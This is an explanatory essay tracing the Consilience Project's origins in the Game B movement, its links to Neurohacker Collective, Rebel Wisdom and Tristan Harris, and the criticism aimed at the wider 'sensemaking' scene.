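# The Consilience Project and its ties to Game B, the sensemaking scene and the AI risk debate

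## The Consilience Project and the Game B movement it grew out of

The Consilience Project is an online publication about risks to civilization and the public's ability to understand them. It launched in 2021 under Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher, and belongs to the Civilization Research Institute, a US nonprofit research organization. Its main subject is sensemaking, which means forming, alone or with others, a picture of the world accurate enough to guide decisions and actions. Schmachtenberger had earlier worked on the ideas of Game B, a small movement whose members set out in the early 2010s to design a successor to present civilization. Many of the project's first advisers and readers came from that movement or from the podcasts and online communities around it.

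The Consilience Project's *About the Project* argues that telling true from false is getting harder just as technology makes wrong decisions more harmful. The team uses the word "metacrisis" for today's ecological, geopolitical, economic and technological dangers and the underlying dynamics that produce them. The thesis that common dynamics underlie all these dangers is contentious, though few people would deny that a war can disrupt supply chains or that a drought can help to start a war. The project presents this thesis as something close to a unified theory of the present.

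One founding partner was Helena, an organization that sets up projects on global problems. Helena's page *The Consilience Project*, from around the time of the launch, describes a plan with two arms. The first would publish coverage of current events that showed readers how the writers had reasoned and corrected for bias, lessons in media literacy and sensemaking, and assessments of critical world events. The second would build a movement. It would pick out promising efforts in education, journalism and social media, present them as parts of one movement, offer prizes for unsolved problems and host discussions between people who disagreed. Donations would pay for everything, with no advertising and no paywall. The project would close after five years so that it didn't become a lasting centre that somebody could capture.

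Helena had described the Consilience Project as an independent nonprofit that intended to close. Five years on from 2021, it has not closed and is now a publication of a standing institute. It no longer publishes on a regular schedule but promises further articles at varying intervals.

The articles carry no bylines. The team credits each one to the whole organization so that readers judge the content rather than the writer, and so that writers can be frank without risking their jobs or courting popularity. The institute takes responsibility for the views. The policy is defensible, but it makes any one person's influence hard to trace. It mentions lead authors, so individuals do take charge of particular pieces, but outsiders can't tell who led which. The current team list has Schmachtenberger under strategy, Zak Stein, an expert in psychology and philosophy, under editorial work and strategy,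 and eleven others. Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall, two of the founders of Game B, are not on it. When an article contains an idea familiar from Game B, a reader can find out who worked at the project and who had known whom, but not who contributed the idea.

### Rutt's paper and the Staunton meetings

Rutt came to Game B from business. He had been chief technology officer of a multinational publishing company and then ran Network Solutions, which registered internet addresses during the dot-com boom and, according to Life Itself's *Jim Rutt*, was sold in 2000 for $15 billion. In Denizen's *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, a podcast interview by Jenny Stefanotti, Rutt said he began to doubt the system around 1994, while he was still an executive. He saw the wealth gap widening and social ties weakening, but had no alternative to propose. After leaving business he joined the Santa Fe Institute,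 a research centre for complexity science (the study of how simple parts interact to produce complex wholes), and he chaired its board from 2009 to 2012. Above all, the subject gave him a sense of how poorly anyone can predict the course of a society.

Hall, who then used the name Greenhall, was a younger trustee at the institute, a technology executive and investor who had developed the DivX video format. After a trustee meeting in about 2008, the two men talked for three or four hours and found that they had similar views. Hall's starting point was that year's financial crisis. He explained in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 8 — Jordan “Greenhall” Hall* that the proposed remedies looked to him like patches on a faulty design, and that he wanted to fix the design itself.

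In 2012 Rutt set out his ideas in a paper of about 64 pages, known as the Rutt Doc or the tome. According to America 2's *Part Six*, for which Rutt gave an interview in September 2025, the paper proposed a new monetary system for the United States. Hall, its first reader, suggested bringing in Bret Weinstein, an evolutionary biologist. Weinstein viewed social change in evolutionary terms and thought a better way of organizing society would spread if it could outcompete the existing one.

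An email circle grew into an online forum, and then eight or nine people flew to Staunton, a small city in Virginia, to decide what to do. They founded the Emancipation Party, whose platform of ten reforms included a "citizenship wage" (in effect a universal basic income), a new monetary system, radical transparency and an end to the drug war. The party had 25 or 30 core members by its launch, but recruiting went badly. Rutt told America 2 that older people liked the idea but younger ones felt sure it was a scam, especially since the party wanted dues. He still rated the reforms very highly when he talked to Denizen, but he had come to think it naive to believe that a party could add them to the existing state and economy without a much wider change in how people live.

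Game B first appeared on the group's whiteboard as Hall's sketch of a ramp that would lead people into the party. Over the following meetings, the ramp replaced the party as the group's focus, until only a few members, including Rutt, still cared about elections. Rutt credits Hall with coining "Game A" for the existing order and "Game B" for whatever would replace it. Thor Muller, a technology entrepreneur, proposed calling the project Game B.

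It is unclear whether all this started in 2012 or 2013. Rutt told Denizen that the first Staunton meeting took place in September 2012 and that the party launched in late 2012. America 2 places the gathering, and the five meetings known as Staunton I to V, in 2013. Rebel Wisdom, a film and podcast outlet that interviewed original members in 2019, also gives 2013, as does Rutt himself in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Bonus* and *Transcript of Episode 51*. The spacing of the meetings makes 2013 more likely for the numbered series. Rutt remembered a meeting about every six weeks, so five meetings from September 2012 would have ended around March 2013, with a sixth due in April, but America 2 dates the sixth meeting, which Rutt cancelled, to August. Perhaps the party work began in the autumn of 2012 and the numbering started later, once Game B had become the subject, but that is a guess,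 and the dates are recollections from years afterwards.

### What the two names mean

Hall's account of Game A centres on the size of human groups. He says that for most of their history, humans lived in bands that seldom grew past about 150 people, the limit the anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed for how many people one person can keep track of. When the land filled up, groups could no longer deal with rivals by moving away. In Hall's account, a new kind of organization then spread because it helped groups get a living from nature, beat other groups and keep members of a large population from cheating one another. It included farming, writing and hierarchy, and neighbours had to flee, submit or adopt it themselves. Hall told listeners of The Jim Rutt Show to expect most of this to be rough and a good part to be simply wrong, a warning worth keeping in mind because the story covers some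 75,000 years in a few minutes.

Hall put the point to Denizen in terms of game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a single round, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. When the same two people play repeatedly, each can answer a defection with a defection, and cooperation becomes worthwhile. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat. Hall argued that in a band of 150, everyone is always playing repeated rounds with everyone else, whereas in a bigger population people meet as near-strangers and drift towards defecting every time.

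Stefanotti had just given the natural reply, that courts and laws arose to do for large societies what memory does for small ones. Hall's argument explains why a large society needs such institutions but doesn't show that they must fail. To argue that, he relies on competition between societies and between firms, where any common authority is weak or missing. In a November 2019 episode of The Jim Rutt Show, he described rivals who take risks they consider reckless because holding back means losing to someone who doesn't. This is usually called a multipolar trap, and his examples included AI research. Technology keeps raising the stakes, so in Hall's view this competition must eventually end in disaster. He credited Schmachtenberger with the language for this argument.

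Hall then divided the damage into three kinds. The first is that weapons become more destructive and easier to get, and here he worried most about gene editing. The second is that the ecosystems people depend on wear down. The third is that advertisers and propagandists use what they learn about human psychology to steer people's choices, and a population subjected to enough of this loses the ability to judge any of its other problems. The Consilience Project took up this third problem when it started two years later.

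Game B is harder to define, partly on purpose. Rutt's short definition was a new social operating system on the scale of a civilization. The writer Jonathan Rowson quotes the movement's wiki, which describes Game B as the "flag on the hill" for an "omni-win" civilization, one in which nobody's gain requires another's loss, and adds that it is not an ideology. Hall told Denizen that neither he nor Rutt had any hand in the wiki, and that people who want a definition so that they can stop thinking will go astray. He has a point, since nobody could have defined industrial society in advance either, but the lack of a clear definition also makes the idea very hard to criticize. Lydia Laurenson, in *RIP Jim Rutt (1953-2026), and Thoughts On Philanthropy And Culture-Building*, remembers meeting Rutt at a Game B dinner in 2013 and finding the group's conversations "so abstract that it drove me up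 the wall".

The wiki does contain one demanding claim, close to Weinstein's original idea, that a Game B system has to outcompete exploitative systems by attracting people who join voluntarily. If Hall is right about Game A, this will be very hard, because the neighboring societies will be the ones that selection has made best at conquest.

### The split and "spore mode"

During the 2013 meetings the group divided over where to begin. One camp wanted to redesign institutions. The other thought institutions could be no better than the people in them, so it put personal development first, with practices ranging from meditation and yoga to psychedelics. Rutt leaned towards institutions and later admitted he had been short-sighted about personal development. Hall was somewhere in between. As an entrepreneur he was comfortable with institutional questions, and the prospect of changing himself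 scared him, but he suspected that the personal development camp had found something important and wanted to hear more. He recalled his frustration as people became militant and could no longer cooperate. Rutt said in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 056* that the fight almost killed the movement.

By the time they spoke to Denizen, both men thought the two programmes reinforce each other. More capable people can run more ambitious institutions, and good institutions, such as schools, produce more capable people. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle what a few dozen volunteers should do first, which was the practical question in 2013.

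The group had other problems besides the quarrel. Members had tried to build their own forum from Reddit's source code and to raise philanthropic money, and the online community was divided over what direction to take. Rutt canceled the sixth Staunton meeting, and the project went into what he named "spore mode", which America 2 dates to January 2014. The name refers to the spores of ferns and fungi, which can lie in the ground for decades until conditions suit them. Members were to scatter, take what they had learned with them, and perhaps start again elsewhere. At its largest, the community had about a hundred members.

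Rutt accepted part of the blame. "We never even had a conversation on governance," he told Denizen. He supposed the members had expected governance to emerge on its own. It didn't, and later attempts to introduce it failed.

The discussion group's breakup is weak evidence against its members' proposals to reorganize the world. Small volunteer groups often break up for ordinary reasons, and a group that never settled how to govern itself is a poor test of what good governance could do. But the breakup does weaken two of the movement's beliefs. The first is that shared aims and good will are enough to produce order. Rutt thought every member was good-hearted, and they still fell out. The second is Hall's emphasis on size. A hundred people is well under Dunbar's number, in the range where repeated dealings are supposed to keep everyone cooperating. Hall could fairly answer that the members were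 never a band in the relevant sense, because they lived across a continent, met every six weeks and otherwise wrote to one another online. But he would then be conceding that living side by side, or depending on one another for a livelihood, matters at least as much as the number of people.

Stefanotti read the dispersal more kindly, suggesting that it may have been the right form of governance for such a project because no central body could have agreed on the design of a civilization. Rutt thought that was a wise way to put it. Dispersal did keep the ideas alive, and interest in Game B returned in 2018. But it is a limited way to settle disputes, because the citizens of a civilization can't all leave when they disagree about money or law. Helena's plan for the Consilience Project, in which a small centre would start a decentralized movement and then retire, is similar, but the similarity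 is weak evidence of borrowing.

By Rutt's account, much of the thinking since the breakup has been about governance. His own proposal was the "Proto-B", a small community that tries out one version of Game B life. The proposal allows for disagreement, since there would be many Proto-Bs with different rules on, for example, how equally to share wealth. From the start they would have common arrangements for trade and for moving between communities, so that whatever worked could spread. Rutt died on 27 May 2026, aged 72. According to Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*, he was working on a book about Game B until the end of his life.

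Others had long since taken over most of the movement's theoretical work. After the Staunton meetings, Hall joined a circle in San Diego that included Schmachtenberger and the philosopher Forrest Landry. Hall told Denizen that both had independently reached much the same conclusions. Landry had his own system, while Schmachtenberger came from integral theory and did not yet use the terms of complexity science. Integral theory is the writer Ken Wilber's attempt to fit science, psychology and spirituality into one scheme. The three worked out a common vocabulary, and Rutt credited them in particular with refining and expanding the theory that came out of Staunton.

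## From Neurohacker Collective and Rebel Wisdom to the project's launch

After the first Game B group broke up, Hall and Daniel Schmachtenberger started a supplement company, Neurohacker Collective, with Schmachtenberger's brother James, who was its chief executive as of 2024. It sold pills meant to sharpen thinking, and from 2016 used the brand name Qualia, a philosophers' term for what an experience is like. America 2 says Hall and Daniel Schmachtenberger founded the company in 2014. The company itself, which changed its name to Qualia Life Sciences in September 2024, gives 2015 (Qualia Life Sciences, 2024). Hall's biography on The Org, a directory of companies and their staff, suggests that the brothers had already started when he arrived. He took an early version of the product for a week, became convinced of its potential and joined them.

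The company's marketing draws on complexity science, the field that Rutt and Hall knew from the Santa Fe Institute. Each formula combines many ingredients, which the company says are meant to support the body's own regulation instead of overriding it. The idea has some basis, since the body often adjusts to a substance that acts on a single process, which is why regular coffee drinkers get less from each cup. But customers can't judge from this principle whether a particular mixture works, and the more ingredients a pill has, the harder it is to test what each one does. The limits of prediction, which Rutt took as a lesson from complexity science, seem a reason for caution about such pills.

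Hall's biography also explains how selling supplements fit with his concern about the fate of civilization. He believed humanity was in the middle of a historic transition that would probably kill everyone but might end very well, and that a good outcome required people to think and act much better, both individually and together. A pill could help with the individual part, which put the company close to the camp at the Staunton meetings that wanted to begin with personal development.

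Neurohacker also brought people together. Forrest Landry advised it, according to America 2. The technology critic Tristan Harris appeared on its podcast, Collective Insights. It also backed Homegrown Humans, a podcast hosted by Jamie Wheal, a writer on peak performance. In Civilization Emerging's transcript *homegrown humans existential risk*, Wheal introduces Schmachtenberger as a dear friend, a member of Neurohacker's founding team and a founder of the Consilience Project. The physician Molly Maloof, whose praise the company cites, later appeared on the project's list of team members and advisers. None of this shows that the supplement business funded the project, which describes itself as purely donation-supported.

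The company changed its name because it had expanded beyond brain products into sleep, skin and ageing. Schmachtenberger was still the company's director of research and development when he became known for talks about the broken state of public information, according to Civilization Emerging's synopsis of the film *The War on Sensemaking*. The two roles were in tension because supplement buyers have great trouble telling good evidence from bad.

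### The Emergence Project and the "San Diego interpretation"

Schmachtenberger also had a think tank, the Emergence Project. America 2 reports that he and Hall launched it in 2018 and that it later became the Consilience Project, but the date is doubtful. An undated biography, RiseUP's *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, names him alone as founder and traces the Emergence Project to his earlier think tank, Strategic Global Solutions. The biography omits Neurohacker, which his later biographies usually mention, so it may well be older than the company. That would put the Emergence Project before 2015, though short biographies leave out a lot. Perhaps Hall joined in 2018, or the two men relaunched the project then for a Game B audience.

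America 2 is the only source for the claim that the Emergence Project became the Consilience Project, but the timing fits. In May 2020 a podcast post, Globehackers' *the only way we'll have a future*, still introduced Schmachtenberger as founder of the Emergence Project, and by the end of that year he was presenting the Consilience Project. Their programmes were very different, however. RiseUP's biography describes a plan to combine data-science tools into a system for allocating the world's resources, along with new forms of economics and governance that would reward behaviour good for life, whereas the Consilience Project set out to publish articles. If one did become the other, the founder and his diagnosis carried over, but the planning system did not.

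In *Rise of the Emergentsia*, the sociologist Brent Cooper (2019) summarized that diagnosis from a post Schmachtenberger wrote in June 2018. Schmachtenberger argued that every catastrophic risk humans create comes from one of two "generator functions", his term for underlying dynamics that keep producing particular crises. One is rivalry, in which people win at others' expense and damage what everyone shares. The other is fragility, which arises because people have replaced or weakened ecosystems that can repair themselves with complicated technical and social systems that can't. He wanted to build a prototype of a whole civilization without either fault, which would then spread by itself. This is very close to Game B, whose proponents also hoped to win by attracting people.

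Schmachtenberger collects his talks and writings on a personal site, Civilization Emerging. It includes a transcript of an event in Encinitas, a beach town near San Diego, where he spoke with Landry and Hall. In the transcript, the host welcomes visitors to a community with a long history of "conscious evolution", going back to the arrival of the yoga teacher Yogananda in the 1930s.

Rutt and Weinstein called this circle's version of Game B the "San Diego interpretation". America 2 lists Wheal, Hall, Schmachtenberger and Landry among its authors and links it to the personal development side of the old argument. Rutt disliked anything that resembled "woo", while Weinstein kept to his evolutionary view. The label therefore marks a real difference among people whom outsiders tend to group together. Schmachtenberger brought to the Consilience Project a version of Game B that two of the movement's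 founders regarded as a variant.

### Rebel Wisdom and the "War on Sensemaking"

Interest in Game B revived after Weinstein discussed it on Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2017. Around that time, two Britons, David Fuller and Alexander Beiner, started Rebel Wisdom. Fuller had spent ten years at Channel 4 News as a reporter, producer and director. Beiner had co-founded a meditation school and helped organize a conference on psychedelics. Rebel Wisdom began releasing films in 2018 and first drew attention for its coverage of the psychologist Jordan Peterson. Its *About Us* argued that people could no longer trust traditional media to make sense of the world, and that an old "operating system" of ideas was breaking down. Fuller and Beiner also ran workshops, online courses and a paid membership.

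In 2019 Rebel Wisdom filmed Hall, Schmachtenberger and Wheal discussing how large groups might think well together without central direction. Members saw the film first. Rebel Wisdom reported that it was by far the most popular of the members-only films, then released it to everyone.

Rebel Wisdom's best-known work with Schmachtenberger, *The War on Sensemaking*, came out on 19 August 2019. A second film followed within months. Conversational Leadership's *video player*, a catalogue of talks, dates the third, with Wheal, and the fifth, again with Schmachtenberger, to 2020. Hall may have used the title before any of them. Avitmarine's *The War On Sensemaking Deep Code Experiment Episode 22*, an automatically generated video index, lists an episode of the same name in what seems to be his own video series, but the index is a poor source and doesn't date the episode.

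According to the first film, companies, governments and media organizations profit from people who are distracted or upset, so they fill public discussion with manipulation and half-truths. This leaves the public unable to decide well, a danger the Consilience Project would later warn about. The writer Andrew Sweeny, in a summary quoted at length in Drossbucket's *speedrun sensemaking* (2021), stresses that the audience is also part of the problem, because people lie to themselves and join in the fighting. He describes mostly personal remedies, in which people seek out challenges that stretch them, listen to those outside their own circle and notice how they react to what they read.

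One remedy, called Rule Omega, is to treat every message as a mixture of signal and noise, so that someone who rejects 95 per cent of a political rant still looks for the 5 per cent that is true. This is good advice for two people who disagree honestly, but Sweeny adds that it works only among people acting in good faith, and in a war on sensemaking many people, by definition, are not. Someone who applied the rule to a skilled propagandist would end up repeating the true 5 per cent that the propagandist had included as bait.

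The blogger behind Drossbucket had set aside an hour to learn where the word "sensemaking" came from. The academic term belongs to Karl Weick, who introduced it to organizational theory in the 1970s. Weick used it, for example, to analyse the Mann Gulch wildfire, in which 13 firefighters died after events stopped fitting what the crew expected. The blogger looked for evidence that Weick had influenced Schmachtenberger and found none. Weick described how people in the middle of events settle on a story good enough to act on, and he thought plausibility mattered more to them than accuracy. Schmachtenberger, by contrast, wants accuracy, and he sees what Weick treats as normal human behaviour as close to the problem. Still, the blogger liked the films' ideas, which seemed a warmer version of the old skeptics' movement.

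The fifth film called the growing inability to make sense of the world an existential problem and presented the Consilience Project as a way to fix it. The film's page on Schmachtenberger's site Civilization Emerging, *War on Sensemaking V*, linked to a form where viewers could offer help. It also announced a live question session for Rebel Wisdom members and the next round of a course, Sensemaking 101. The project was therefore recruiting directly from the scene's audience before it had published much, which ties it to the scene more firmly than any resemblance between its articles and the films.

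### Who was there at the launch

An older version of The Consilience Project's team page, with a 2021 copyright notice, lists 76 staff and advisers. They include Rutt, Wheal, Fuller, Harris and Hall, who is described as "Founder of Game B". The heading over Hall's entry, "Strategic Intelligence", confirms what America 2 reported about him but makes it less impressive, because other people are listed under "Market Intelligence", "Cultural Intelligence" or "Military Intelligence". These look like fields in which a person could be consulted, and Hall's heading is not evidence that he ran a department. The list also doesn't show how much work anyone did.

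Rutt's part is clearer because he disclosed it on air. When he interviewed Schmachtenberger for The Jim Rutt Show at the launch, he said he had advised the project since near its beginning. Schmachtenberger recalled in the same conversation that Hall had introduced them. That makes Hall the link between the original Game B group and the project's leader, whether or not he later worked on the project.

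Samo Burja, a member of the startup team, came by a different route. He had founded Bismarck Analysis, a consulting firm that studies why institutions work or decay. The firm was a partner organization, as was Helena, and Burja's colleague Ben Landau-Taylor also contributed to the project. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 034*, which is rough and unrevised, Burja seems to say he had a part in an article on democracy and the epistemic commons, meaning the shared information and habits of inquiry that a society's decisions depend on. If so, it is one of the few unsigned articles that outsiders can link to a named contributor.

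Zak Stein came from educational testing, where he had co-founded the company Lectica. At the launch, Schmachtenberger credited him with the idea that education is how a civilization reproduces itself, by passing on the abilities it needs to keep going. The 2021 list also includes a former head of advertising at Facebook, the technology chief of an Obama campaign, two retired US Air Force colonels and a former White House security official. The Game B and podcast circles supplied the leader, the introductions and the first audience, but not the whole team.

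### What the project kept from Game B and what it changed

The diagnosis is largely the same. In the launch interview Rutt dated the start of Game A, somewhat playfully, to the founding of the Bank of England in the 1690s. By his account it set out to give most people a tolerable life, achieved this in the West by the mid-1950s, and had no brakes because nobody in 1694 could have imagined needing any. Schmachtenberger began with the atomic bomb, which made war between great powers unwinnable. He said the post-war order kept the peace through trade and growth, but that growth is now reaching the planet's limits and long supply chains spread local failures widely. Both men held that earlier solutions had caused the current problems.

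Schmachtenberger argued that defining a problem narrowly tends to push the harm somewhere else, and that the people who then suffer it fight the solution. For example, someone trying to slow climate change might grow plants that absorb carbon and feed them nitrogen fertilizer, but the runoff would create more dead zones in the sea. He wanted to describe the world's problems together, fully enough that the description would serve as a specification for better institutions.

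Game B aims to build a new civilization. The project's stated goal was more modest, to educate a public that could design and run better institutions. But Schmachtenberger also maintained that no existing system, including capitalism and socialism, could cope with present technology, so an ambitious reader could easily conclude that a new civilization was needed.

Like others in Game B, Schmachtenberger insisted that change has to come from below. He worried that a few people with powerful technology would impose new institutions on everyone else, and he hoped that public education would prevent this. An education project also offered a way to avoid the quarrel that had split the Staunton group, because it works on people and institutions at once.

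The Consilience Project differed from Game B most in its method. Game B's founders had tried a political party and then discussed experimental communities, whereas the project published three kinds of article. A "foundation series" set out its social theory. "Situational assessments" applied the theory to subjects such as Taiwan and the Brazilian rainforest. "MetaNews" traced how the media had told a story, and one piece examined the claim that somebody had planted pallets of bricks at the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. Burja hoped that specialists would read an article in their own field, find it sound and then trust the others. He also said that imitators would be welcome, because the team cared more about raising standards everywhere than about getting credit.

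This was much more concrete than anything the Staunton group had produced. Readers can check what happened with the bricks and judge whether an article on Taiwan is good. It was also more conventional, because Schmachtenberger and Rutt were in effect asking the institutions of Game A to do their old job better. Schmachtenberger spoke of an open society's need for educated citizens and an honest press, and Rutt responded by citing Madison and Jefferson.

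### Criticism of the scene

The sharpest critics of the 2019 joint film were Chris Kavanagh and Matthew Browne, two academics who host the podcast Decoding the Gurus. In the podcast's *Episode 55* they mocked it as "sensemaking about sensemaking about sensemaking". They complained, according to the episode description in Chartable's *Making Sense about Making Sense of Sensemaking*, that nobody can say exactly what "sensemaking" means, yet some people think it is the solution to all of humanity's problems. They made much the same complaint about Hall, Peterson and the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke in their podcast's *A Sense-Making Odyssey, Part 2* (2025).

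Hall holds that nobody can simply be told what sensemaking is, a position the critics relay with some glee. It is less evasive than it sounds, since nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a definition. But anyone can see whether a cyclist stays upright, and people who claim an unusual skill at judging the world should be able to point to judgements that turned out well. The scene never kept a track record, which would have answered Kavanagh and Browne better than a definition. Sweeny had at least warned, in his summary of the first film, that people could hand their thinking over to the concepts themselves.

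The scene also relied heavily on a few gifted speakers. Cooper coined the word "gobschmacht" for the feeling of being beguiled and astonished by Schmachtenberger's eloquence, and he meant it as praise. The Consilience Project's unsigned articles are a serious answer to the worry about this reliance, because they name no author for readers to admire. But the project had introduced itself to the public in a film built around its most admired speaker.

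Insularity is harder to excuse. Fuller's outlet promoted a project that had Fuller on its list by 2021. Wheal interviewed his friend on a podcast backed by that friend's company. Before talking to Burja, Rutt told listeners that he would be gentler than usual because he believed in the project and wanted to help it. He deserves credit for saying so, but his listeners still didn't hear the hard questions. Guests and hosts in a small podcasting world also do one another favours, and rude guests don't get invited back. The members did sometimes look outward. In December 2022, Wheal took up Kavanagh and Browne's standing offer of a right of reply and talked for more than two and a half hours in Metacast's *Guru Right to Reply with Jamie Wheal* (2022). Rebel Wisdom conceded that it had featured many more men than women, and in September 2022 it ran an episode on the subject, which Audible lists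 among its last.

At the launch, Schmachtenberger already had a reply to criticism about the lack of practical results. He thought solutions fail because people misunderstand the problems, while many others think the world understands its problems well enough and should start solving them. The fertilizer example partly supports him. But he offered no test for when a problem is understood well enough to act on, and without one the analysis can go on forever.

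Some of the doubts came from inside Rebel Wisdom. In *Gazing into the Abyss*, an episode of a BBC radio series about online gurus, Helen Lewis (2022) described how Fuller had left mainstream journalism in his excitement over Peterson and other dissident thinkers, and four years later was wondering where it had gone wrong. By then he and Beiner were closing Rebel Wisdom. Its last listed episodes date from 28 September 2022, and it announced a festival in London for 5 November, "the Last Campfire", with Schmachtenberger as a speaker. Fuller later discussed the decision to close on the podcast Other Life, along with the damage Covid had done to public intellectual life and audience capture, in which a broadcaster drifts towards whatever the audience rewards. He had come to think that "heterodoxy", the contrarian movement that first drew him in, had exhausted itself.

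## Tristan Harris and the Center for Humane Technology

Schmachtenberger's ideas probably reached their largest audience through his friend Tristan Harris. Harris studied computer science at Stanford, where he took a class on persuasive technology with the founders of Instagram. After Google bought his company, he worked at Google as a design ethicist, studying how products affect their users. In 2018 he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. According to the How I Built This episode *The peril (and promise) of AI with Tristan Harris* (2024), he wanted to teach technology leaders and policymakers about the harms of social media at the time. Most people know him from the 2020 Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*.

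In March 2026 Harris told Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), that he had his main idea in 2013, the year of a hike in Santa Cruz that he remembers as a turning point. The idea is that apps and websites compete for human attention, which is finite, so each has to make ever cruder appeals to keep up with the rest. Harris calls this the race to the bottom of the brain stem. After the hike he wrote a presentation telling his colleagues at Google that they had a moral responsibility to deal with it.

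Around the same time, Harris read *Salt Sugar Fat*, Michael Moss's book on the food industry. He retold one of its stories in *Tristan Harris on Our Social Dilemma*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show recorded in January 2021. The big food companies met to discuss limits on all three ingredients but couldn't agree. One company then set limits alone, but its sales lagged, Wall Street complained, and it went back to business as usual. The story describes a multipolar trap, though not by name. Harris may have added the language of game theory later, but he seems to have had the reasoning before he met Schmachtenberger.

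### The Neurohacker interview

Schmachtenberger interviewed Harris for Collective Insights, the podcast of his supplement company. The transcript on his site Civilization Emerging, *How Social Media and Ai Hijack Your Brain*, is undated, but the conversation almost certainly took place in 2018, because Schmachtenberger mentions the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke that March, and Harris says a statement Mark Zuckerberg made in 2017 was from "last year". Schmachtenberger also says they had been having such conversations for a couple of years, so they probably met around 2016.

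This makes some borrowings impossible to trace. In *A More Ergonomic Relationship with Tech*, a Stanford eCorner talk from May 2017, Harris compared the extraction of attention to the depletion of natural resources. He could have thought of the comparison himself or heard it from his new friend.

Harris did, however, say in the interview that he had learned a lot from talking with Schmachtenberger about how personalized feeds affect sensemaking. He explained that Facebook gives every user a different feed because showing people that a dispute is complicated, and that many others disagree with them, would hold their attention less well, and Facebook would lose them to YouTube or Twitter. Schmachtenberger gave the example of the Standing Rock pipeline protests in North Dakota. Some people's feeds convinced them that everybody supported the protesters, while other people's feeds portrayed the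 protesters as terrorists. When he asked what this does to people's ability to make sense of the world, Harris answered that sensemaking "becomes totally fractured". Harris now thought this fracturing more dangerous than addiction or lost time.

That was a change of emphasis. In his first campaign, Time Well Spent, Harris had complained about how people spend their time. He repeated the new point when Schmachtenberger wasn't there, which suggests he wasn't just being polite to his host. In *Tristan Harris on Humane Tech*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show from around the start of 2020, he said his biggest fear was the breakdown of sensemaking and that Schmachtenberger had explained it clearly.

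### Is technology a neutral tool?

Harris rejects the common view that technology is just a tool, like a hammer, and that its effects depend entirely on how people use it. He points to the imbalance between users and the companies that make the technology. He told Rutt that the hammer in your shed doesn't have a thousand PhDs behind it working out how to make you use it.

In the Neurohacker interview, Schmachtenberger played a Facebook executive and argued that the company only gives people what they click on, and that anything else would be paternalism. Harris asked him to imagine someone who is offered a box of doughnuts every time he says he wants to go to the gym. Eating the doughnuts doesn't mean he was lying about the gym. Whoever arranges the options influences the choice, so Facebook already has this influence and can only decide how to use it.

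Schmachtenberger's argument was broader. He argued that human infants stay helpless much longer than other animals because they have to adapt to whatever world they are born into, whether the Arctic or a city. Environments therefore shape what people believe and how they behave, and anyone who builds an environment shapes the people in it, even without a business model that depends on hooking them. The Consilience Project's essay *Technology Is Not Values Neutral* extends this claim to technology in general.

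The two versions lead to different remedies. If Harris is right, an ordinary hammer is neutral, and social media could come close if companies stopped selling attention. He told Rutt that he would love technology to go back to being "a servant and a tool". If the broader argument is right, technology was never just a tool, and Facebook would still be responsible for the habits and values it encouraged even if it carried no advertising. Either man could have arrived at the basic claim without the other, since the historian Melvin Kranzberg had written in the 1980s that technology is neither good nor bad, and not neutral either.

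### Credits on the Jim Rutt Show

On Rutt's show in 2020, Harris credited Schmachtenberger with the argument that fast-growing technology does too many kinds of harm for anyone to clean up afterwards, so people have to stop it at its source. Harris also quoted him as saying that people with the power of gods need the wisdom, love and prudence of gods, and noted that Schmachtenberger seemed to have taken this from the futurist Barbara Marx Hubbard.

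The most practical proposal in the conversation, which Harris credited to Forrest Landry, among others, was to require Facebook by law to act in its users' interest. Doctors and psychotherapists already have this duty because they know far more than their patients, who have to trust them. Harris argued that Facebook should have it too, since it knows its users at least as intimately. He compared Facebook to a priest who hears the confessions of 2.7 billion people and sells what he learns to advertisers.

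In the same conversation he used "multipolar traps" and "generator function" without attributing them to anyone. He called advertising one generator function of online harm and the lack of any way to verify identity another. "Generator function" is Schmachtenberger's term, so Harris very likely got it from him. But people don't usually cite sources in conversation, and Rutt already knew all these people.

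The most widely heard borrowing from Schmachtenberger is a line in *The Social Dilemma*. Near the end, Justin Rosenstein, who helped create Facebook's like button, says that in the present economy a whale is worth more dead than alive and a tree is worth more as timber, and that people are now the whale and the tree. Harris told Rutt in 2021 that Rosenstein had borrowed this from "our friend Daniel Schmachtenberger". Harris estimated that 100 million people had seen the film.

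Harris was much less drawn to Game B. In 2020 Rutt told him that he was working with Schmachtenberger and others on a fundamental reform of society, because Rutt didn't believe the existing one could solve such problems. Harris agreed that the problem was enormous but immediately turned the conversation back to technology companies. He thought that about a thousand people, including executives, designers and a few regulators, could make many of the needed changes. A year later he wanted a "constitutional convention" for the digital world. Both are plans for repairing Game A. He spoke of smart people he and Rutt knew "in the Game B group", which suggests that he knew its members but didn't share their programme.

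### The June 2021 episode

The exchange became most open on the Center's own podcast, Your Undivided Attention. In June 2021 the Center's staff published the episode *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021) and introduced the guest as a "friend and mentor" of Harris. They linked to the Consilience Project and its article on democracy and the epistemic commons, and said they looked forward to using Schmachtenberger's ideas in later episodes.

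Schmachtenberger argued that addiction, disinformation, polarization and climate change are symptoms of one deeper problem, the metacrisis. To illustrate his usual warning about narrow solutions, he said that if conservationists stop elephant poaching but ignore the poachers' hunger, the poachers may turn to an even rarer animal. Fact-checking can similarly backfire by deepening polarization.

Schmachtenberger now counted three generator functions: rivalry, which he kept from before; the wearing down of what people depend on, from the biosphere to their own attention; and technology that makes better versions of itself at an accelerating rate. He claimed that a civilization that fails to deal with all three will destroy itself. Attention, Harris's subject, was now part of Schmachtenberger's scheme, so the influence may have run both ways.

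He then described two "attractors", or states towards which the world is drifting. One is oppression, for which his example was China's digital authoritarianism. The other is chaos, in which Western states fail to restrain the market. He wanted a third attractor that avoids both, and he thought it had to come from a well-educated public supported by humane technology. "Humane technology" is the Center's own phrase, and its staff may have added it when they wrote the summary.

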